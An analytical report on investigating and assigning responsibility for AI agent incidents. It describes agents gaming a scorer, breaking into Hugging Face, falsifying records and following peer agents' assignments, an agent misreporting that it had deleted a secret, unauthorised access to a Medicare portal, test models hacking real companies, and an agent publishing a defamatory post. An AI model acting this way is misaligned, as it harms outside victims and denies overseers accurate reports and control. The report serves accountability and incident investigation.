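Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a diagnosis by checking whether the correction it proposes makes the agent succeed. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A second model reads a failed run and identifies one step and a replacement action. The software restores the simulation to the moment before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It also does five runs with the original action, as placebos, because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway. If four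 of the corrected runs and one of the placebos succeed, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

The best of 13 recent models scored 51.3 points on average over 62 failures, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. One strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to correct the last step instead of a step it chose, so always guessing the last step did not work here.

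This is more encouraging than the 30% on TraceElephant, but the two results measure different things. Canale and Soulis accept that a repair can succeed without correcting the earliest cause. In the kettle trace, corrections at step 2 and step 4 could each earn full marks. The shop can therefore learn from the test how to prevent another bad refund and still not know which agent was at fault for the last one.

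The method also depends on restoring the original conditions exactly. Canale and Soulis used a simulation built for this purpose, and only tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts. In a real shop, a web page may have changed or the supplier may have replaced the model. A re-run would then show what a similar agent tends to do in similar circumstances, which is weaker evidence about the original incident. An incident with hundreds of agents, like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is even harder to reconstruct.

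### What a useful record contains

Since it may be impossible to re-create what happened, the shop has to decide beforehand what to record. TraceElephant is a good start because it captures each agent's full input as well as its tool calls and their results. But its steps are numbered without clock times, and it has no fields for permissions or for the person who delegated the task. A developer can debug a test system without this information, but an investigator needs it to establish who answers for a payment.

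| What to record | What it would settle in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Full input at each step, including anything from memory | Did the checking agent ever receive the delivery record? |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and refund policy | Did an update on Friday come before the first bad refund? |
| Permissions at the time | Could the order agent have opened the delivery record? |
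| Tool calls and their raw results | Did the database return a wrong date, or did the agent invent one? |
| Timestamps | Did the payment go out before or after the approval? |
| Identity of the acting agent | Which of several identical agents approved this refund? |
| Person or agent that delegated the task | On whose authority did it act? |

The agent's own account cannot replace such a record, because it can be wrong. Ash, the agent that wiped its email set-up, wrongly reported that the secret was gone. The record should come from the software around the agent, as it does in TraceElephant. An agent that can run any command on its own machine could alter or delete the log, so in that case the shop should also keep the log somewhere else.

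Recording an agent's stated reasoning is less important than it may seem. Chen and colleagues note that Who&When already includes some reasoning text, but it lacks the information each agent had when it made its decision. For example, a checking agent might write "the date is correct" whether or not it had seen the delivery record.

### Identity and delegation

Recording which agent acted and on whose authority is harder than it looks, because many business systems are designed on the assumption that each account belongs to one person. A clerk logs in, the database checks what her account is allowed to do, and the log records her name beside each change.

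Suppose the clerk starts the refund agent from her own account to clear a backlog. The agent creates three sub-agents, and one of those creates another. If they all use her login, the log will show her name beside every payment, including payments by an agent she did not know existed. Each sub-agent will also have all of her permissions, even though it may only need to read one order. The shop could instead give the agents a shared account, but then the log would show only that a refund agent had acted, not which one or on whose behalf.

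Registering each agent separately would help trace failures, but an administrator cannot do this by hand for sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds. An agent may also serve several clerks at once, so its permissions should depend on whose request it is handling. An account with one fixed set of permissions does not allow this.

A better system would automatically give each new agent its own identity and link it to the person or agent that created it. Each link would record the task, the permissions and when they expire. An investigator could then follow the links from a payment back to the clerk. The links would also let the system stop any sub-agent from getting more access than its parent, and cut off a whole branch of agents at once.

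Such a chain shows where the authority came from, but not who was at fault. The clerk, for example, may have had no reason to expect a fourth sub-agent. The chain also breaks if an agent passes work to another company's agent and that company keeps no compatible record.

### The proposal for explicit provenance

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes recording provenance, a documented history of how an outcome came about. The record would measure how much each party contributed, let an investigator trace that contribution, and be available early enough for someone to stop the agent before it does harm.

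They measure a party's causal contribution, κ, as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had the party's decisions been absent or neutral).

Suppose one company supplied the order agent in the kettle trace and another supplied the checking agent. If either company had avoided its error, the shop would have kept its $40, so κ is 1 − 0 = 1 for both. A company bears responsibility only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge foreseeability by an objective standard, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by neglecting its own safety tests. Each responsible party's share is proportional to its κ. Institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, bear the remaining share, so that all the shares add up to 1.

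The formula doesn't fix the size of the institutions' share. The two suppliers could take 50% each, leaving nothing for institutions, or 30% each, leaving 40%, and both splits would satisfy the conditions.

It also fails when either of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm. Say the order agent invents a recent date, and the shop has separately loaded an old policy that allows refunds for 90 days. The 71-day-old kettle would still have qualified if only one error had been removed, so κ is 0 for both parties and neither counts as responsible. Lawyers and philosophers have long known that tests of whether harm would have happened without a given act have this problem, and a more detailed log does not solve it.

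Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical anchor that nobody can observe directly. In preliminary experiments, they tested the easier task of predicting from the first part of a trace whether an agent would fail. The monitors they trained to do this performed substantially better than chance on four benchmarks. Such predictions could help people stop an agent in time, but they don't identify the cause of the failure.

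In an example from Hu and colleagues, a monitor linked badly aimed search queries to a failure risk of 0.51 on a set of web-navigation tasks. They assign part of the responsibility to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying the skill's limits. But the monitor's results show only that such queries often precede failure, and Hu and colleagues themselves added the developer's duty to specify limits.

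The more practical part of the proposal is that, before anyone deploys the agent, all parties should write down their obligations and the points at which they can intervene. If the order agent's supplier has promised never to report a date without a source, the kettle trace shows that the supplier broke its promise, and nobody has to calculate κ. IMDA also advises settling duties in advance.

### What the records cost

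Hu and colleagues consider the objection that provenance would be expensive and would favour large companies. They reply that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records would. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small company still has to pay for its own system. They also want tests of every combination of components that might be active together, which looks unworkable if taken literally. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, which a company could perhaps test, but over a million combinations of all sizes.

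They do not estimate the cost of storage, which is probably low for text. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens and the agent receives the whole history at each step. A 30-step refund then involves 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 232,500 tokens of input, or a little under one megabyte. At 300 refunds a day, the shop would collect about 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Storing each message only once would reduce that to about 7 gigabytes. Screenshots from a computer-use agent would take much more space.

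Privacy is the harder problem. A full trace of the refund agent contains names, addresses, complaints and perhaps health details that a customer mentioned in passing. It may also contain the supplier's confidential instructions. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using public test tasks and a browser with no personal history, then filtering the traces and inspecting each one by hand. A shop with real customers can't avoid it this way. It can redact the inputs, but in TraceElephant, the investigating agent got worse at finding the decisive step when information was removed, and removing the inputs hurt most.

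The shop could keep full inputs only for actions it cannot easily undo, delete them after a few months, and let very few people read them. It could keep records of versions, permissions and delegation links for longer, since these reveal less about customers. It would then be unable to fully explain some older refunds.

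## Who investigates a large incident, and can outsiders check the account?

The shop in the refund example has the logs it needs to investigate its own agent. But when an agent harms someone outside the company that runs it, the victim usually can't see the logs. The company holds most of the evidence about its own conduct, and everyone else depends on what it agrees to show them. Outsiders depended on OpenAI in this way after two incidents in the summer of 2026, both involving agents it was evaluating. OpenAI let independent researchers examine its records after one incident, but waited about a month to tell the victim of the other what it had found.

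### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and many continued after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

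Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues investigated and concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents were guarding against a check that OpenAI had never implemented, and could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

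The new explanation is plausible but not certain. It rests partly on a language model's classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. They went back twice in August, for six days in all, and revised their account substantially each time.

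At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their analysis suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of that activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators already had some of these, so the total rose to about 1,300.

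To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent behind each one. They found the exact action that sent the message in 93 cases and the likely agent in six more. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good test because the investigators did not have to take OpenAI's word that it had handed over every transcript, though they still relied on it for the collection of messages.

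The extra transcripts led the investigators to correct a mistake. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, until the last visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was the name of an agent, and a successor using the same name had sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. A report based on the first visit would have missed one of the main organisers. The investigators also learned late that agents had falsified parts of some records.

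The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test favoured stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI supplied the true times of a few sample actions for checking, so some of the information still existed. An investigator with more time, or the power to demand the data, might have obtained more of it.

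About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun an agent from an earlier point with one message changed to see whether it still joined the attack. They had to infer causes from the transcripts, and even the best methods usually miss the decisive step in a long trace when they rely on reading alone.

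### An investigator that had taken part

The message board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once the fragments were joined, there were roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The transcripts were harder to review because many ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Three people reading full time would need about twelve years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

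Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave them. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted. The investigators did not catch it misleading them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed.

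The investigators had clearer evidence of ordinary errors by the model. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked samples by hand, but single messages were hard to interpret without the surrounding context. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

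Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check and at least removed the worry about a participant judging its peers. But it might have required OpenAI to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### Requests that may have passed for instructions

OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But agents sent each other requests and assignments on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues think the recipients may have taken these as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this.

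Delegated work is supposed to be traceable to a person who authorized it. If an agent accepts assignments from any other agent, an investigator who tries to find out who authorized its actions will reach another agent that had no authority to do so. Hundreds of agents can then end up acting on one agent's bad idea without anyone having approved it.

It also affects which human decisions an investigator should examine. If each agent joined to pass its own test, the investigator should look mostly at the impossible tasks and at how OpenAI trained its agents to pursue a goal. If the agents were following orders from their peers, removing the impossible tasks would not fix the problem, and OpenAI needs to look at how it taught them whose requests to follow.

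Both explanations are probably partly true. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the classification listed a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for 25, and an interest in the scorer as a reason for 97. An agent could have several reasons, and nobody checked these labels carefully either.

One exchange shows that agents could defer to each other even when the answer was no. An agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another refused because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

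Wijk and colleagues could not follow up the suggestion about training, because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded most of the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, and most of the use of unsanctioned message boards by agents in training, which had been going on since May.

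On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the effect of the benchmark. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its remediation plans. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

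METR had recently described what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's summary of that proposal makes it possible to compare the two.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
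| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| An assessment of the planned fixes | Out of scope |

METR had accepted that a full investigation could take months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind. It covered the agents' actions in far more detail than OpenAI's choices before and after the attack.

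OpenAI could also redact any information that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version of the report, and the investigators paraphrased others. It removed some details of how the main model was trained. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether anything important was missing, and they reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, because only the investigators and OpenAI have seen both versions.

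OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, apart from the computing credits. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues admit that these considerations affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by its substantive claims. The admission is unusually frank, but readers cannot tell which passages changed as a result.

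### Powers or an invitation?

These terms make a fairly strong case for investigators with independent powers. When investigators need a company's invitation, the company can decline to give one, and it has most reason to decline when the facts are worst. An investigator with legal powers could choose the period to examine, ask about safeguards, demand that the company preserve the model, and publish findings without the company's consent.

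In Bovens's terms, Wijk and colleagues filled only part of the role of a forum. They could question OpenAI and judge how its agents had behaved, but they had no mandate to judge the company's precautions and no power to impose consequences. Regulators or customers could use the report to impose consequences, but they would have to find out about the precautions some other way.

The investigators argue for early voluntary access mostly on practical grounds. They could question researchers and request data while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more transcripts and raised the limits on how fast they could analyse them. The investigators published on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing the scope. Negotiating access for a formal inquiry might have taken that long. They also worry that harsher treatment would make the next company less willing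 to cooperate.

That is a good reason to keep voluntary access, but it does not show that voluntary access is enough. The worry about the next company is also a reason to keep legal powers in reserve, because an investigator who could require access would have less need to protect the relationship. A law could allow a quick voluntary inquiry and still let a public body step in when a company refuses or when the agreed questions omit something important.

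Investigative powers alone would not give a public investigator the capacity to examine a large incident. In early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That daily amount is more than Wijk and colleagues used in their whole investigation. A public investigator would need a comparable budget, or computing power supplied by the company under investigation, as well as people who can tell when an AI analyst is wrong. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, has called for capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents, according to the magazine's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

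### The Medicare portal

An investigation can start only if somebody knows an incident happened. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face also counted about 17,600 automated actions in its own logs. By contrast, the operator of an Australian government website had noticed nothing.

In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicine in Australia gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Most of the dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's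 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
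| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute are told |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that partial information was better than none. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

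Some checking before sending a warning is reasonable, especially for a company that has now notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents. But Services Australia needed very little information to act. Its staff took the portal offline the same day they confirmed the weakness. During the month OpenAI spent checking, the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same way in.

OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Kwon said the people involved had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now notifies victims before it fully understands an incident, and he said it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

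The government was slow too, and the prime minister's office first heard about the breach nine days after the email, partly because the agency was confirming the weakness and had rated the impact as low. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. A victim may have its own reasons to keep an incident quiet, so a duty to tell the victim would not ensure that the public finds out.

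The hearing came closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than the Hugging Face investigation did. Elected politicians questioned an executive about the company's conduct, and the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". The formal consequences have been slight. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

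The hearing also left gaps that only documents could fill. At a senator's request, a minister tabled nearly 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November, which allowed Information Age to reconstruct the government's response almost hour by hour. But the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own explanation of how it handled the breach internally between 12 August and 10 September.

### Is there a duty to report?

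OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident and announced that reporting would become mandatory. The review had recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to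 introduce a bill in 2027 under which a regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly.

Much will depend on when the deadline starts. If it starts when a company discovers a breach, it could shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 54 days before the discovery. It might even give companies a reason not to look for breaches. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. A reporting rule would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run. OpenAI says it now monitors them during training, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet.

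The review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, which would reduce their incentive not to look for them. It also recommended that officials consider a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. This could partly counteract the protection, because a company that fears prosecution may hesitate to report facts that would reveal its failure unless the law makes clear how far the protection extends.

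Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind these recommendations because the government has withheld the full report. Albanese suggested that it did so for national security reasons. The review was also not fully independent. The prime minister's department ran it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered and whose staff had taken a day and a half to see the warning.

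## How does responsibility spread among the parties behind an agent?

OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face and entered the Medicare portal, so nobody doubted which company had to explain itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when a shop buys a refund agent, because one company trained the model, another built the agent around it, others supply the tools, and the shop's own staff wrote the refund policy. When something goes wrong, each party knows only part of what happened.

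### What each party knows

In the refund case, the knowledge and control of the five kinds of party in IMDA's value chain would usually look something like this:

| Party | Knows | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model and its updates | Whether a given refund was correct |
| Agent provider | How the agent plans, and which tools it was tested with | The agent's software, default limits and logging | How the developer trained the model; the shop's unwritten exceptions |
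| Tool provider | What its tool does and which calls it receives | The tool's data format and access rules | Why the agent made a call |
| Deployer (the shop) | Its policy, its customers and its losses | Permissions, spending caps and whether to run the agent at all | The suppliers' internal tests and some of their changes |
| User | What they asked for and what they got | Their own requests and, for staff, approvals | Almost everything in between |

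The people who notice the harm often can't see what caused it. The shop sees money leaving its account, but only the model developer can say exactly what changed in Friday's update. Even if the developer runs the model on its own servers and processes every request, it can't tell a wrong delivery date from a right one. If the shop's supplier downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere, the developer doesn't receive the requests at all.

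One company can also fill several of these roles. The chain can be longer than the shop realises, because the agent provider may rent part of its system from a provider the shop has never heard of.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Suppose the bad weekend began with a small change to the order-lookup tool. On Friday, the tool provider changed the "date" field from the delivery date to the date of the last edit to the order record. A customer's complaint counted as an edit, so every order with a complaint now looked recent, and the agent refunded purchases that were months old.

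Each party has a defence. The tool provider announced the change in its release notes. The agent provider tests its product against the tool every month, and the next test was two weeks away. The model developer can point out that the model used the field as instructed. The shop had capped the size of each refund but not the weekend's total, because the agent had never overspent before. A clerk approved the larger refunds on a screen that showed her the wrong date.

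The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Writing about government decisions, he wanted to judge each official by whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought it a mistake simply to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or the whole group, whose members contributed in very different ways.

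The most common excuse along an agent's value chain will probably be "we didn't know", and it will often be true. The excuse is weaker for a party that could easily have found out. The agent provider only had to read the release notes, whereas the clerk would have had to look up every order in another system.

Yet the clerk may well get the blame, since her name is next to the approvals. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 paper of that name. She argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

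One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, when in fact it was stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but the people who designed the panel had given them a misleading light.

### Why nobody pays for the check

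Spreading a loss over several parties can also make the loss more likely. Suppose a thorough check of how the agent handles changes to its tools would cost $30,000 and reduce the expected harm by $100,000. A company that bears the whole loss will pay for the check, because it expects to save $70,000 overall.

Now let five parties bear equal shares of the loss. Each would save only $20,000 by paying $30,000, so none of them does it, and together they forgo the $70,000. In general, a party acting alone has a financial reason to buy a check only if

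its share of the loss × the reduction in expected harm > the cost of the check.

With these numbers, someone would need to bear more than 30% of the loss, but the parties can get the check done in other ways.

| Arrangement | Cost to a party that takes part | What it saves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party bears the whole loss | $30,000 | $100,000 | It buys the check |
| Five equal shares, each acting alone | $30,000 | $20,000 | Nobody buys it |
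| Five equal shares, cost split five ways | $6,000 | $20,000 | All gain $14,000 |
| Five equal shares, one party has the duty to check and pays a $25,000 penalty if it doesn't | $30,000 | $45,000 | That party buys it |

The penalty in the last row could be much smaller. The party with the duty would lose $10,000 by doing the check, so a penalty that is certain to apply only has to exceed that amount. If others would discover a missed check only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20,000. A duty with no penalty doesn't change the financial incentive, although some companies would keep their promise anyway.

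Splitting the cost works only if the parties agree beforehand. If one refuses to pay, the other four can still buy the check for $7,500 each and gain from it, while the one that refused gets its $20,000 saving without paying, so each party has a reason to hold back. Any of the five would profit from buying a $15,000 check alone, but even that check may go unbought if each expects another to pay.

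It also matters who can do the check. The tool provider might do it for $30,000 because it has the source code, while the shop, testing from outside, might have to spend $120,000. If the shop bears the whole loss, it won't spend $120,000 to save $100,000. It should instead pay the tool provider to do the check, if it knows the tool is the weak point.

Real companies rarely know these figures, and they also care about their reputations. The actual shares depend on courts and contracts. But the example shows how five competent companies can fail to take an obvious precaution without any of them being reckless.

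### Four developers and one tester

In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed those systems. In a statement quoted in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent testing company. The error had given the model internet access.

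Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that both companies also pointed to a misconfiguration. Willison reports that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Irregular said Meta's incident was the same problem others had already disclosed. It stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and that no issues remained open.

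Irregular's denial of a sandbox escape is fair, since the environment was already connected to the internet. But the connection does not explain why the models attacked real companies. Anthropic has published more detail about its own three incidents, which shows what else contributed.

Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the "flag", the hidden item it had to find. In four test runs, the made-up target had the same name as a real, active website, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic also ran the tests without the filters and monitoring it uses on its public models, and says that these would have blocked what Claude did. Removing such safeguards makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but it meant that safety depended almost entirely on the machines being offline.

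So Irregular's mistake was necessary for the breaches, and if Anthropic is right about its safeguards, its decision to remove them was necessary too. A spokesperson who names only one of these causes may be telling the truth but still mislead people about who could have prevented the harm. Another incident that summer involved no misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

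Anyone who can run commands on a machine can find out in seconds whether it reaches the internet by trying to open a public web page, so the effort of checking is unlikely to be why the open connection was missed. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents was in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic's monitoring revealed it. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had affected real organisations. Each company probably assumed that the other had made sure the machines were offline, though neither has said so.

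Irregular was best placed to check, because one fix on its side would have protected all its customers, while a developer that checked its own tests would have protected only itself unless it told the others. If the same fault caused the Gemini incidents in May, someone who noticed it in April could have prevented them.

### The agent with an anonymous owner

In other cases, it is hard to find anyone who will answer for the agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in each contribution. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past work and personal information and published a blog post that called him insecure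 and prejudiced and presented invented details as fact.

The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can install without giving a name. Shambaugh pointed out that no company could shut such agents down, because the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and worked with models from many sources. Whoever had deployed the agent was in theory responsible for it, but Shambaugh had no way to find that person.

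The owner came forward anonymously later that month. He said he had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see if it could fix bugs in scientific software. He had told it to blog frequently, and when it reported a comment, he usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", according to a copy of his statement in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He said he had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online. He left the agent running for six days afterwards.

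The owner also published the file that defined the agent's personality, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces it. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God", told it not to stand down if it was right, and invited it to edit the file. The owner said he could not tell which model had added or changed some of the lines.

The agent's owner had most of the control over it, although several companies and developers were also involved. He chose the task, told the agent to publish and to stop asking him, and could have switched it off at any time. He may not have foreseen this post, but an agent with those instructions was likely to write something unpleasant about somebody eventually. He switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent did. OpenClaw's developers encouraged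 the agent, in its default personality file, to rewrite that file. GitHub, the code-sharing site, hosted the agent's account.

All of this relies on the owner's account. Shambaugh believes him, but nobody can question him without knowing his name. Responsibility is hard to assign here because the owner is anonymous, not because it is spread too widely. It would have been fairly easy to assign if OpenClaw or GitHub had required agents to link to an identifiable owner, though such a rule would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

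The news site Ars Technica covered the same affair with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. In this case Shambaugh knew exactly whom to complain to, and after he objected on his blog, the site took the article down and admitted what had happened. The agent's owner has apologised too, but no court, employer or website has been able to ask him why he let the agent run for those six days.

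### Whom do people blame?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people assign blame when an AI system does harm. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings were separate, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

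In the simplest story, the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. A larger experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user told it to hack the accounts, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the scores were almost the same as when it chose only the method.

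The next experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the orders and a human carried them out. When the AI told the human to hack the accounts, people still blamed the human more, 87 to 57. They seem to expect a human, but not a machine, to refuse such an order.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. They analysed answers from 159 of the 160 people they recruited. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the method, the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, and judged it about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring test results.

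Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged. Ratings of the user fell clearly when the AI had chosen the method, and less when the user had ordered the crime. The drop is surprising because the new version also made the user look worse, by having them leave the AI unsupervised. But its size is uncertain, because the two versions were tested in separate experiments with different participants, and those in the later one were about nine years older on average.

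People also blamed the user less when the story divided the AI into parts. In the last experiment, a language model made the plan and a separate "agentic tool" carried it out. Where the AI chose the method, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. If jurors or journalists react the same way, a company could make itself look less responsible just by describing its system as having more components.

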